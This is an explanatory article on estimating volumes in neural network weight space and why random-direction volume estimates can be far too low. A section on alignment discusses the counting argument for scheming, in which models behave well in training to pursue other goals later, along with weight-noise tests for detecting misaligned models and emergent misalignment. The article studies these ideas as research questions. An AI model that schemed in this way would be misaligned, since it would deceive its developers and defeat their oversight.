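# Estimating volumes and probabilities in neural network weight space: high-dimensional errors and what they mean for alignment claims

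## Volume in weight space and the safety claims that rest on it

A neural network's output depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Weight space has one dimension for each weight, so every point in it is a complete network. It may have a few thousand dimensions for a small image classifier and many billions for a large language model. Volume in weight space measures how much of the space produces a given behaviour, such as reading handwritten digits correctly or refusing harmful requests. Volume may help explain why trained networks do well on new data. It is also used in arguments about AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Some of these arguments hold that a dangerous kind of network is likely because such networks are numerous. Others hold that a model is safe because random changes to its weights leave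 its good behaviour in place. Nobody can compute the relevant volumes exactly for a network of realistic size, and Scherlis and Belrose found in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) that a simple estimate can be off by millions of orders of magnitude.

### Losses, curvatures and regions

Training starts from random weights, each usually drawn from a Gaussian (a bell curve) or a uniform distribution. This initialisation distribution serves as the prior, the probability distribution over weights before training. An optimiser then repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which measures how badly the network performs on the training data. Most optimisers are variants of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a small batch of examples to estimate the direction in which the loss falls fastest and takes a short step that way.

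At a minimum of the loss, the slope is zero in every direction, and the directions differ only in how sharply the loss curves upward. The eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_N of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, are the curvatures along N perpendicular principal directions. For a small displacement with components δ₁, …, δ_N along those directions, the loss rises by about ½(λ₁δ₁² + … + λ_Nδ_N²). The weight settings that raise the loss by at most ε therefore approximately form an ellipsoid, with half-width √(2ε/λᵢ) along direction i. A small eigenvalue means a flat direction, in which the weights can move far before the loss rises noticeably. The volume of the ellipsoid is proportional to the product of all N half-widths.

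Loss compares a network's outputs with the right answers, but researchers often use the KL divergence to compare the outputs of two networks. For two probability distributions p and q over the same outputs, it is the sum of p·log(p/q), which is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If one language model gives two candidate words a probability of 0.5 each and another gives them 0.57 and 0.43, the divergence is about 0.01 nats. Scherlis and Belrose used 0.01 nats as the tolerance for the divergence, averaged over a set of inputs, in most of their measurements.

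A behaviour then becomes a region of weight space, containing all weight settings for which some cost, such as the loss or the KL divergence from a reference model, stays below a threshold. The choice of cost matters because two networks can have the same loss while making mistakes on different examples, so "performs this task well" is a much looser condition than "acts like this particular model". A behaviour has no definite volume until someone has specified the cost, the inputs and the threshold. This is easy for digit recognition, but it is far from obvious what the cost function should be for a disposition such as honesty.

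### Geometry with a million dimensions

Volume is a product over dimensions, so small differences in each dimension multiply. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, note that a minimum twice as flat along every one of N parameters fills 2^N times the volume. If one region is only 1 percent wider than another in each of a million dimensions, its volume is larger by a factor of about 10^4321. That is too large for a double-precision number, so researchers work with the logarithm of the volume, or log-volume.

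Scherlis and Belrose studied Pythia 31M, a small language model with roughly 31 million parameters. They estimated the chance that a draw from the initialisation distribution would land in the region around the trained model where outputs stay within 0.01 nats of the trained model's. Their estimate was one in 10^360,000,000, or nearly twelve factors of ten per parameter. Their method tends to underestimate, so the true probability may be far greater. An error of a factor of two per parameter would shift the exponent by about nine million.

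The same multiplication puts nearly all of a high-dimensional solid's volume near its surface. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) derives from the formula for a ball's volume that shrinking the radius by a fraction ε leaves (1 − ε)^d of the volume in d dimensions. In a million dimensions, an outer skin five millionths of the radius thick holds more than 99 percent of the ball's volume. Most of the volume of a behavioural region likewise tends to lie far from its centre, so tests very close to a trained network provide little information about most of the region.

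Gaussian distributions have a similar property. If d weights are drawn independently, each with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the squared length of the resulting vector is a sum of d independent terms that average σ², so the length is very close to σ√d. For a million weights, the chance that the squared length is off by 1 percent or more is below one in 100,000, according to a bound in *Mathematics of Data Science*. Mathematicians call this thin-shell concentration, and *Thin-shell concentration for random vectors in Orlicz balls* (2020) uses the term for a wider family of distributions. The density of the Gaussian is highest at the centre, but the region near the centre has so little volume that draws almost never land there. Adding Gaussian noise to a million weights therefore moves them an almost fixed distance in a random direction.

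Two random directions in such a space are almost always nearly perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between them is typically of order 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. For a million dimensions that is 0.001, which puts the angle within about a tenth of a degree of 90. Only one of the two directions has to be random, so random noise has almost no component along the direction in which further training moves a model, or along the line from one trained network to another.

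The result for a single direction extends to any fixed k-dimensional subspace, on which a random unit vector has a squared projection of about k/d. *Lecture Notes on Randomized Linear Algebra* (2016) explains that the squared components add up to one by Pythagoras' theorem and no axis is special, so each component contributes 1/d on average and k of them contribute k/d. Suppose a behaviour depends on only 100 directions out of a million. A random step of length one puts about a ten-thousandth of its squared length into those directions, so it moves the weights about 0.01 along them. Moving them one unit along these directions would take noise about 100 units long. By the tail bounds in *Mathematics of Data Science*, the squared projection in this example falls below half its average or rises above twice its average in fewer than one draw in 10,000. A model that withstands random noise may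 be robust in general, or the noise may have moved it too little along the few directions that would break it.

### Quantities that go by the name of volume

The most inclusive quantity is the prior probability of a behaviour, μ₀(A). It is the chance that weights drawn from the prior fall in A, the region containing every network with that behaviour, however different their weights.

Local volume describes the region around one trained network, called the anchor. Scherlis and Belrose define it as the prior probability, or the plain volume, of the largest star domain around the anchor in which the cost stays below the threshold. A straight line from the anchor to any point in a star domain stays inside the domain, so researchers can estimate its size by measuring the distance to the edge along random directions. Local volume excludes networks with the same behaviour that lie around a bend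 in the low-cost region or in a distant part of weight space.

A behaviour can have a high prior probability even if each network that shows it has a small local volume, provided there are enough such networks. Fan and colleagues needed this distinction to interpret their results. On image data, the minimum that training found had a larger volume than the minima they compared it with. On two toy problems, one with points along a spiral and one in modular arithmetic, its volume was sometimes smaller. They suggest that small minima of this type may be so numerous that together they fill more space. This is possible, but their method cannot confirm it because it measures one minimum at a time. The differences in volume were also about as large as the variation between random seeds.

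Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics, uses the rate at which a volume shrinks instead of its size. Let V(c) be the volume of the nearby weights whose loss exceeds the minimum by at most c. As c goes to zero, V(c) shrinks roughly like c^λ, where λ is called the learning coefficient. For the ellipsoid described above, every half-width is proportional to √c, so λ is N/2. Directions of zero curvature can make λ smaller. Two regions can have the same λ even if one is a billion times larger than the other.

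The evidence, also called the marginal likelihood, is the average of the likelihood over the whole prior:

Z = ∫ p(D | θ) π(θ) dθ,

where D is the data, θ the weights and π the prior density. If the likelihood were one inside a region and zero outside it, the evidence would equal the prior probability of that region. Real likelihoods vary smoothly, so the evidence mixes how well networks fit with how much room the good ones have. *Automatic Laplace Collapsed Sampling* (2026) describes the effect as an Occam penalty: a model that fits well only in a small part of its prior range loses out according to the ratio of posterior to prior volume. In the usual approximation around a single peak, which *Evidence Slopes and Effective Dimension in Singular Linear Models* (2026) sets out, the width of the peak enters through the term −½ log det H, where H is the Hessian of the negative log posterior.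 This is the logarithm of the product of half-widths again, up to a constant.

Physicists use another variant, called local entropy. In *Dataset Complexity Shapes Finite-Distance Loss Geometry in Neural Networks* (2026), it is a normalised log-volume of good weight settings at a fixed distance from a trained network, giving more weight to those with lower loss. The paper calls it an "effective solution volume".

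None of these is the probability that training produces the behaviour, which is what a forecast about real AI systems requires. Scherlis and Belrose show how the two are related. Let f(θ) be the factor by which training has raised or lowered the probability density at θ, compared with the prior. Then

log P(training ends in A) = log μ₀(A) + log (average of f over A),

with the average taken under the prior restricted to A. For two regions A and B, the log of the odds is a volume ratio plus a density ratio. Before training f equals one everywhere, and volume decides everything. Afterwards the density term can be just as large as the volume term. If every training run ended in the Pythia region described above, f would have to average about 10^360,000,000 there on their estimate of its volume. A modest relative preference of the optimiser could therefore reverse a huge advantage in volume.

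The volume hypothesis is that training finds networks that generalise well mainly because they fill more of the low-loss part of weight space. In the strongest form of the hypothesis, the density ratio vanishes for regions with equal training loss. Scherlis and Belrose think this form is probably false for real networks. The experimental evidence is also mixed. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) contrast earlier experiments in which randomly drawn networks with zero training error generalised poorly with density estimates that used methods from molecular dynamics and supported the hypothesis.

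### Counting copies of the same network

Part of the gap between local volume and prior probability is simple to calculate. A hidden layer computes the sum Σ aⱼσ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ), where unit j has incoming weights wⱼ, bias bⱼ and outgoing weights aⱼ, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. The order of the terms doesn't affect the sum, so swapping two units, together with all their weights, gives a different point in weight space with exactly the same function.

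A layer of n units has n! equivalent arrangements. *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles* (Brea, Simsek and colleagues, 2019) adds the condition that all the units must differ, since swapping two identical units leaves the weights unchanged. For 512 units, there are about 10^1166 arrangements. The counts for each layer multiply, and *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) gives totals of 10^3498 for three layers of 512 units and 10^55109 for ResNet50, a common image classifier.

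The usual initialisation draws all units of a layer from the same distribution, so each permuted copy of a network has the same local volume as the original. If the star domains around the copies do not overlap, the prior probability of the behaviour is at least 10^1166 times the local volume for a single layer of 512 units. This correction is small relative to a log-volume of hundreds of millions. It also cancels in a comparison of two networks of the same architecture, provided that neither has duplicate units. The number of truly different networks with each behaviour does not cancel, and it cannot be derived from symmetry.

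Some evidence suggests that the networks SGD finds differ less than one might expect. After reordering the hidden units, Ainsworth and colleagues could move in a straight line between the weights of two independently trained image classifiers without crossing a barrier of higher loss. But they also constructed solutions that no reordering connects in this way. Ordinary training does not find such solutions, but an argument about all networks with a given behaviour has to include them.

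Brea and colleagues constructed smooth paths between the copies, passing through points where two units coincide and can be swapped. The loss rises and then falls along such a path, so whether the copies form one connected region or many separate ones depends on the loss threshold. Because these paths can bend, a star domain around one copy may not reach the next even where a path exists.

### Rescaling and the choice of coordinates

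Networks also have continuous symmetries. Many use the rectifier, an activation function that replaces negative inputs with zero and keeps positive ones unchanged. Multiplying its input by a positive number α multiplies its output by α, so multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by α and dividing its outgoing weights by α leaves the network's function unchanged. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) describes this symmetry for single neurons. Standard attention heads, the components language models use to relate words to one another, have a larger continuous symmetry. Their scores depend only on the product of two matrices, so a change to one can cancel an invertible change to the other. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, 2025) attributes a significant part of the redundancy in weight space to symmetries.

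Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, used rescaling to prove that plain volume can be useless for comparing minima. Their argument applies to a rectifier network with one hidden layer, n₁ weights before it and n₂ after it, at a minimum where neither set is all zero. The loss stays within the tolerance throughout some small box of volume v around the minimum. Multiplying the first set of weights by α > 0 and dividing the second by α leaves the network's output unchanged, so it carries this box to another acceptable box, with volume v·α^(n₁−n₂). If n₁ is larger than n₂, this volume grows without limit as α grows; if n₁ is smaller, it does so as α goes to zero. If the two are equal, every rescaled box has volume v, but α can be chosen to give infinitely many disjoint boxes, whose total volume is infinite. All the boxes belong to one connected region,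 so every such minimum has infinite volume, whether the network generalises well or badly.

Curvature has a related defect. Rescaling divides the second derivatives with respect to the first layer by α² and multiplies those with respect to the second by α², so the same function can correspond to a gentle minimum or an extremely sharp one.

The problem would remain without this particular symmetry, because volume also depends on the choice of coordinates. Suppose a programmer stores a positive weight θ as its logarithm. The intervals from 1 to 2 and from 10 to 11 are equally wide in θ, but the first is about seven times as wide as the second in log θ. Over a million weights, this change of coordinates could shift the ratio of two volumes by a factor of 7^1,000,000 without changing any network. Dinh and colleagues make the point with weight normalisation, a practical technique that stores a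 weight vector's length and direction separately.

*The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (2023) replies that these results come from leaving out the metric, the rule for measuring distance. The determinant of the Hessian, a popular measure of flatness, depends on the coordinates, but this dependence disappears if one states which metric is in use and transforms it along with the Hessian. This is correct, though it leaves open which metric to start from.

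A prior plays the same role for volumes. If the density transforms together with the coordinates, relabelling them doesn't change the probability of a set of networks. Because the total probability is one, no region can have infinite volume under the prior. This mattered in practice for Scherlis and Belrose because some pixels in their test set of digit images were never used, so the weights attached to those pixels had no effect and the region extended infinitely far along them. Under a Gaussian prior, a weight with no effect contributes a factor of one. The initialisation distribution is a natural candidate for the prior because training starts from it.

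A Gaussian prior does not make local volume a property of the function alone. Two equivalent networks that differ by a large rescaling lie at different distances from the origin, and one may be far out in the tail of the prior, where there is little probability. Plain local volume, by contrast, is sometimes unchanged by rescaling. Rescaling maps straight lines to straight lines, so it maps one anchor's star domain onto the other's, and the volumes are equal whenever n₁ = n₂. Fan and colleagues give an example in which they are identical. In general, however, local volumes describe particular weight settings, and part of any difference between them may come from the scale of the weights.

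### Four claims about alignment

The counting argument for scheming holds that training is likely to produce schemers, models that behave well in training in order to pursue other goals later, because so many possible goals would lead a model to do this. The argument needs the probability that training produces a schemer, but a count of goals does not give even the prior probability without an estimate of how much of weight space each goal fills. The density term is also needed. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith allows that if SGD selects against schemers, this might quickly outweigh the count.

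The safety-basin claim is that an aligned model lies in a neighbourhood of weight space where random perturbations leave its refusals intact. Testing this claim requires measuring the local volume around the model, or the share of perturbations of a given length that preserve refusal. Drawing a conclusion about fine-tuning (further training on new data) requires measuring the distance to the edge of the neighbourhood in the direction that fine-tuning moves the weights.

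A third claim is that weight noise can expose misaligned models, because their behaviour changes differently under noise from that of aligned models. This claim depends on each model's average behaviour over a thin shell around it in weight space, at a fixed noise level, which a log-volume cannot replace.

The last claim is that broad misalignment, which shows up across many topics, is more stable under weight perturbations than misalignment confined to one narrow task. Testing this requires comparing local volumes, or the rise in loss at equal distances, around two anchors with the same architecture and tolerance. Using that stability to explain why training ends in broad misalignment would also require the training probability.

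## Measuring a region along random directions

One way to estimate local volume is to move in a straight line from the anchor in a random direction and record how far the weights can go before the behaviour changes. Huang, Emam and colleagues used this method in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2019) to compare trained networks, and Scherlis and Belrose extended it to other behaviours and to priors. The method is unbiased, meaning that its average estimate over all possible draws of directions equals the true volume. But with any number of directions a computer could test, the estimate is almost always far too small.

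### The estimator step by step

For a network with n weights, the procedure is as follows.

1. Draw n independent Gaussian numbers and divide them by the length of the resulting vector. This gives a unit vector u that is equally likely to point in any direction.
2. Find the radius r(u), the distance from the anchor along u at which the cost reaches the tolerance. A binary search brackets this distance and then keeps halving the bracket.
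3. Repeat for k directions, raise each radius to the power n, and average the results.
4. Multiply by ω_n = π^(n/2)/Γ(1 + n/2), the volume of a ball of radius one in n dimensions (Γ extends the factorial to fractions).

The estimate is therefore

V ≈ ω_n · (1/k) · [r(u₁)^n + … + r(u_k)^n].

The power n appears because a narrow cone widens with distance from the anchor. At distance s its cross-section is proportional to s^(n−1), so its volume out to radius r is proportional to r^n/n. Adding up the volumes of the cones in all directions gives the volume of the star domain. The constant is ω_n, the volume of the unit ball, because the unit ball has radius one in every direction.

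Twenty steps of binary search locate the radius to about one part in a million. In a network with 31 million weights, that error changes the volume by about 13 orders of magnitude, which is negligible when the exponent is in the hundreds of millions. More seriously, the loss may rise above the tolerance and later fall below it again. Binary search can then return a later crossing, beyond the edge of the star domain. Fan and colleagues instead step outwards, evaluating the loss about 100 times per direction.

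Under a Gaussian prior, Scherlis and Belrose replace r^n in the third step with the integral of the prior density times s^(n−1) from the anchor out to the radius. This avoids infinite results in directions where the radius is infinite, according to a post by EleutherAI, their research group.

### From low-loss basins to a language model

Huang and colleagues studied why training so rarely finds networks that fit the training data but fail on new data. They made such networks by "poisoning" the loss with a term that rewards wrong answers on extra examples. On photographs of house numbers, an ordinary network and a poisoned one both classified every training image correctly, but the ordinary network reached 97.1 percent test accuracy and the poisoned one 28.2 percent. The researchers defined a network's basin as the nearby weight settings with a loss below 0.1, and measured its radius in 3,000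 random directions. The basins of the ordinary networks were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger in volume than those of the poisoned ones. In a network with 269,722 weights, the size of another classifier in the paper, a radius 9 percent longer would account for a difference of 10,000 orders of magnitude.

Their definition did not specify how far "nearby" extends. Scherlis and Belrose showed that the procedure measures the star domain around the anchor, and replaced the loss with the KL divergence from the anchor's outputs. They used this version to get their figure of one in 10^360,000,000 for Pythia 31M, averaging the divergence over 20 passages of text, or 10,926 tokens (words and pieces of words).

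The first version of their paper described the method as estimating the probability of the whole region corresponding to a behaviour. The second version refers only to a localised neighbourhood of the anchor. The narrower wording is the accurate one because a star domain leaves out distant networks with the same behaviour.

The Pythia figure also depends on where the anchor lies in the prior. The density of a Gaussian falls by a factor of e^(t²/2) at t standard deviations from its centre. If training moves a weight out to five standard deviations, that alone lowers the density by a factor of more than 100,000, however wide the region is. A low prior probability can therefore mean that a region is narrow, that training has moved the weights a long way, or both.

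### Why the estimate is almost always too low

Suppose the region is an ellipsoid centred on the anchor, with half-widths a₁, …, a_n. If u has components u₁, …, u_n along the axes, the radius satisfies

1/r² = u₁²/a₁² + … + u_n²/a_n².

Each u_i² averages 1/n. When n is large and no small group of axes dominates, the sum of u_i²/a_i² for a typical direction is close to the average of the values 1/a_i². A typical r² is then close to the harmonic mean of the squared half-widths, which is the reciprocal of the average of their reciprocals. The true volume is a₁·a₂·…·a_n times the volume of the unit ball, so a ball with the same volume would have an r² equal to the geometric mean of the squared half-widths.

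The harmonic mean is never larger than the geometric mean, and it is much smaller when the half-widths vary a lot. Nearly every random direction has some component along the short axes, so a line in that direction leaves the region long before it reaches the region's full extent along the long axes.

An ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions with 500 half-widths of 1 and 500 of 10 has a volume of 10^500 unit balls. Along a random direction, the squared radius is typically close to the harmonic mean of the squared half-widths, which is 2/(1 + 0.01), or about 1.98. A typical radius is therefore about 1.41, which gives a volume estimate of 1.98^500, or about 10^148 unit balls. The typical estimate from one direction is too low by about 352 orders of magnitude.

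Just over half of this ellipsoid's volume lies along directions that have at least 99 percent of their squared length in the long axes. A random direction typically has its squared length split almost evenly between the long and short axes, and the chance of drawing one that reaches 99 percent is below one in 10^350. The estimator is unbiased only because these rare directions would contribute extremely large values. Averaging more directions helps very little, raising the typical estimate to about 10^178 with 1,000 directions and about 10^193 with a million.

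Researchers report the logarithm of the estimate, which is biased even though the estimate itself is not. Suppose an estimate is 1 or 10^100 with equal probability. Its average is 5 × 10^99, but its average exponent is only 50. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a logarithm can never exceed the logarithm of the average, and the difference is called the Jensen gap. Scherlis and Belrose note that the gap is σ²/2 if the log-estimate follows a Gaussian with standard deviation σ in nats. This formula underestimates the gap for the ellipsoid above, accounting for only 104 of the 352 missing orders of magnitude. The log-estimate looks Gaussian near its centre, but the volume comes from directions so far into the tail that the approximation fails.

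In practice, the largest term almost determines the average in the third step. The average of k positive numbers is at most the largest number and at least the largest divided by k, so with 1,000 directions the average is at most three orders of magnitude below the largest term. Scherlis and Belrose found the final estimate very close to the largest sample even in a network with only 4,810 weights. This also explains why Fan and colleagues' estimates rose when the number of directions increased from 50 to 500, since a larger sample tends to contain a larger maximum.

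Fan and colleagues accept that the absolute numbers are unreliable but defend comparisons between minima. They argue that the differences in their image experiments are larger than the numerical errors, and they saw the same trends with 50 directions as with 500. The estimated ratio is right for two ellipsoids of the same shape but different sizes, because both estimates fall short by the same factor on average. It is wrong when one region has a wider spread of half-widths than the other. Repeating the measurement with more directions would not reveal this error, since both sets would miss the same long axes.

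The estimator is nearly insensitive to very flat directions, which may also affect how volume appears to grow with the tolerance. For an exactly quadratic cost, the volume grows as the tolerance to the power n/2. Scherlis and Belrose found roughly this exponent for Pythia, which conflicts with earlier measurements of the learning coefficient. They suspect that their estimator is responsible, because if the steep directions are close to quadratic, the whole region will look more quadratic than it is.

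### How much the estimates vary

A natural way to judge the method's accuracy is by how much its result varies between directions. Scherlis and Belrose derive a formula for this variation, but the last step of their derivation appears to contain an error.

Let λ_i = 1/a_i². With a tolerance of ½, the λ_i are the curvatures of the cost, so half-widths of 1 and 10 correspond to curvatures of 1 and 0.01. Let q = λ₁u₁² + … + λ_n u_n². Then r^n = q^(−n/2), and the log of the estimate from one direction is −(n/2)·log q plus a constant.

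The variance of q is a standard result. *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing* (2026) gives it for random vectors of length √n as 2n/(n + 2) times the sum of the squared deviations of the λ_i from their mean. Going to unit vectors divides q by n and its variance by n², so

Var(q) = 2/(n + 2) · Var(λ),

where Var(λ) is the average squared deviation. Scherlis and Belrose have the same expression. It also agrees with a theorem by Mathur, Moka and Botev (2021), in *Variance Reduction for Matrix Computations with Applications to Gaussian Processes*, in the special case where only one λ_i differs from zero.

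For small fluctuations, the variance of log q is approximately the variance of q divided by its squared mean. This equals 2/(n + 2) times CV², where CV is the coefficient of variation of the curvatures, their standard deviation divided by their mean. Multiplying log q by −n/2 multiplies its variance by n²/4, which gives

Var(log-estimate) ≈ n²/(2(n + 2)) · CV².

The formula in Scherlis and Belrose's appendix has n³ where this one has n², so it is too large by a factor of n. For large n, the corrected standard deviation is about CV·√(n/2). If CV stays fixed as networks grow, the standard deviation grows in proportion to √n, not n as they state in a footnote.

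In the 1,000-dimensional example, CV² is about 0.96, and the corrected standard deviation is 22 nats, or 9.5 orders of magnitude. The printed formula would give about 300 orders of magnitude. A direct calculation agrees with the corrected figure. The share of a random direction's squared length that falls on the short axes has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.022, and a change of 0.022 in that share changes r^n by between nine and ten orders of magnitude.

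The estimator is still inaccurate after the correction, and the variation between directions is a worse guide to its error than the printed formula implies. The shortfall of 352 orders of magnitude is 37 times the corrected standard deviation, but nearly equal to the one the printed formula gives. With the same mixture of half-widths in a million dimensions, the shortfall would grow a thousandfold, to about 352,000 orders, while the standard deviation would grow only to about 300. Estimates from different directions can therefore agree closely with one another even when all of them are far too low.

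Scherlis and Belrose report that their samples vary over thousands or millions of orders of magnitude. The corrected formula allows this only if the curvatures are very unequal. For 31 million weights and a CV of one, it gives a standard deviation of about 1,700 orders of magnitude. A standard deviation of a million orders would require a CV of nearly 600, roughly the value when 90 equally steep directions carry all the curvature and the other 31 million are flat. The standard deviation can therefore grow in proportion to n, but high dimension alone doesn't ensure this. The curvature must also stay concentrated in a roughly fixed number of directions as the network grows.

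### Noise measures the trace, volume the determinant

Random directions are much better at measuring average curvature. A random step of length s raises a quadratic cost by ½s²q, where q is the curvature along that step. The average of q over all directions is the mean curvature, which equals the trace of the Hessian (the sum of its eigenvalues) divided by n. Numerical analysts use the same fact to estimate the trace of a matrix too large to write down, by averaging its response to random vectors. *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing* recommends the method for crude estimates, since each additional decimal digit of accuracy takes about a hundred times the work. For the ellipsoid above, a single direction typically gives the mean curvature to within about 4 percent.

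The volume depends instead on the determinant, the product of the eigenvalues, through the same term −½ log det H that appears in the evidence. For comparison with the ellipsoid above, a region whose curvatures are all 0.5, also in 1,000 dimensions, has a half-width of √2 in every direction, so it is a ball with a volume of 2^500 (about 10^150.5) unit balls.

| | Half-widths of 1 and 10 | All half-widths √2 |
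|---|---|---|
| Mean curvature | 0.505 | 0.5 |
| True volume, in unit balls | 10^500 | 10^150.5 |
| Typical estimate from one direction | 10^148 | 10^150.5 |
| Typical estimate from 1,000 directions | 10^178 | 10^150.5 |

Equal amounts of noise raise the loss by nearly the same amount in the two regions, yet one region is about 10^350 times larger than the other. Estimates from a single random direction rank them in the wrong order about 59 percent of the time. Estimates from 1,000 directions rank them correctly but put the difference at about 28 orders of magnitude instead of 350.

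For a given mean curvature, an ellipsoid has the smallest volume when all its curvatures are equal, because the geometric mean of positive numbers never exceeds their arithmetic mean. The response to noise therefore gives a lower bound on the volume but no upper bound. If the long half-widths in the example increased from 10 to 100, the volume would grow by a factor of 10^500, but the mean curvature would fall by only 1 percent.

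Researchers sometimes use a model's average sensitivity to random noise as a stand-in for local volume. In a test for misaligned models, EleutherAI took a large change in behaviour at a fixed noise level as a sign of low local volume. This inference is sound only if the models being compared have similar distributions of curvature. Safety tests that add random noise to a model's weights also measure average sensitivity. This is useful, but it can be the same in two regions of vastly different volume.

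*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) keeps the two kinds of measurement separate. It studies models that become broadly misaligned after training on a narrow task, and examines a small set of weight directions linked to a model's persona. It reports a 6.92-fold ratio of summed curvature, which is a ratio of traces. Separately, it estimates a learning coefficient that is about ten times as large for the persona directions as for a matched random set. This second ratio is less secure because the estimate for the persona directions combines three sampling temperatures, while the estimate for the random set uses only one. It also isn't a ratio of volumes, because learning coefficients leave out overall scale.

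Random vectors can also be used to estimate the determinant, but this takes more computation. The logarithm of a determinant equals the trace of the matrix's logarithm, so one can average the response of log H to random vectors instead of the response of H. Mathur and colleagues describe existing methods that do this with the Lanczos algorithm, which approximates the effect of log H on a vector by repeatedly multiplying by H. The matrix must have only positive eigenvalues, which rules out networks with exactly flat directions. The result would also describe only the ellipsoid that fits the curvature at the anchor. Scherlis and Belrose instead measure the actual distance to the edge and use a preconditioner to make flatter directions more likely to be drawn.

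## Importance sampling and what a lower bound can show

Drawing flatter directions more often is a form of importance sampling, a general method for measuring something that ordinary random draws almost never hit. Theorems about importance sampling show how many draws an accurate estimate needs, and in weight space that number is usually far too large to be practical. The estimates are still useful as lower bounds on a region's volume, but comparing the lower bounds for two regions cannot show which is larger.

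### Samples and weights

The chance of at least 90 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin is about 1.5 × 10^−17, so a simulation of fair coins would need nearly 10^17 runs to see it once. Simulating a coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time produces at least 90 heads in more than half of all runs. To correct for the bias, each run gets a weight equal to the probability of its exact sequence with the fair coin divided by its probability with the biased one. Averaging the weights, with zero for every run that has fewer than 90 heads, gives an unbiased estimate for the fair coin. A few thousand runs bring the estimate within a few percent of the true value.

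Importance sampling estimates a quantity under one distribution, the target, using samples from another, the proposal. Each sample is weighted by its target density divided by its proposal density. *Advances in Importance Sampling* (Elvira and Martino, 2021) traces the method to 1950, when physicists used it to estimate how often nuclear particles penetrate a shield. The ideal proposal draws each point in proportion to its contribution to the answer, so a single sample gives the exact result. But constructing this proposal requires already knowing the answer.

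With a poor proposal, a few samples carry most of the total weight. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size,

ESS = 1/(w̄₁² + … + w̄_N²),

where w̄ᵢ is the weight of sample i divided by the sum of all N weights. If the weights are equal, the ESS is N; if one weight dwarfs the rest, it is about one. It is meant to approximate the number of draws from the target itself that would be as accurate as the weighted sample.

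### How many samples an accurate estimate needs

The random-direction method is also a form of importance sampling. The target distribution is the distribution of directions from the anchor to uniformly random points in the star domain. Its density is proportional to r(u)^n, so directions in which the region extends farther are more likely. The method instead draws directions uniformly, so the uniform distribution is the proposal and r(u)^n is the weight, up to a constant.

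Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that under fairly general conditions an accurate estimate requires about e^D samples. Here D is the KL divergence between target and proposal, which is the average, over draws from the target, of the logarithm of the ratio of target density to proposal density. If that logarithm typically fluctuates by s, somewhat more than e^(D+s) samples are enough, while somewhat fewer than e^(D−s) will very probably underestimate the total.

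For the ellipsoid with 500 half-widths of 1 and 500 of 10, D is about 810 nats. Along the direction of a point drawn uniformly from the ellipsoid, the squared radius is close to the arithmetic mean of the squared half-widths, 50.5, so the weight r^1000 is about 50.5^500. The average weight over uniform directions is the true volume, 10^500 unit balls. D is about the log of the ratio of these two values, 500·log 5.05, so an accurate estimate needs about e^810, or 10^352, directions.

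Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, give a more precise threshold. If the weights are scaled to average one, the estimate converges exactly when the weight of a typical draw from the target becomes negligible compared with the number of samples. With 10^352 directions, about half of the ellipsoid's volume would still lie along directions too rare to appear, so the estimate would be low by a factor of about two. That error is trivial for a log-volume, but even getting within 100 orders of magnitude of the true volume would take about 10^75 directions, which is also infeasible.

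The size of the error from one direction is a poor guide to the number of directions needed to correct it. For an ellipsoid with 900 half-widths of 1 and 100 of 10, a typical single direction gives a volume 77 orders of magnitude too low, compared with 352 for the even split. Yet an accurate estimate would take more than 10^400 directions, because a random direction is less likely to point along the few long axes. The shortfall corresponds to the KL divergence averaged over the proposal, and the required sample size corresponds to the divergence averaged over the target. These divergences happen to agree for the even split. Physicists have found the same asymmetry when they estimate energy differences by repeatedly driving a system from one state to another. According to *Rare events and the convergence of exponentially averaged work values*, the number of runs needed grows exponentially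 with the energy wasted in the reverse process, not in the process they are running.

### Why diagnostics can look healthy

Nobody knows D for a real network, because calculating it requires knowing the shape of the region that the method is meant to measure. Researchers therefore tend to judge an estimate from the samples. Elvira and Martino warn that a high ESS does not show that the estimate is good, although a low ESS suggests that it is poor.

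Suppose a region in a million dimensions extends to radius 2 in one of every 10^50 directions and to radius 1 in all the others. The rare directions contain more than 10^300,000 times as much volume as the rest. A thousand random directions would almost certainly all give a radius of 1. The weights would then be equal, the ESS would be 1,000, and the estimated error would be zero. A diagnostic computed from these samples could not detect the missing volume, because none of the samples fell in the rare directions.

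Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) list related defects of the effective sample size formula in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*. The formula uses only the weights and ignores where the samples fell. Its value also never drops below one, although the quantity it approximates is zero when the estimator has infinite variance.

The estimated variance has the same weakness. Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that for any tolerance there is a sample size, the same for every problem, at which the estimated variance is very likely to be below the tolerance. A test based on it would therefore very likely pass at that sample size, however hard the problem is. The sample size in their proof can be as large as 10^303 for a tolerance of 0.1, so the theorem matters mainly in principle, but they also give a small coin-toss example in which the estimated error is misleading. They propose looking instead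 at the largest weight's average share of the total. This share must be small once the estimate has converged, but it can also be small before then. In their example, the target puts half its probability on one point out of N, and all the weights are equal until a sample hits that point.

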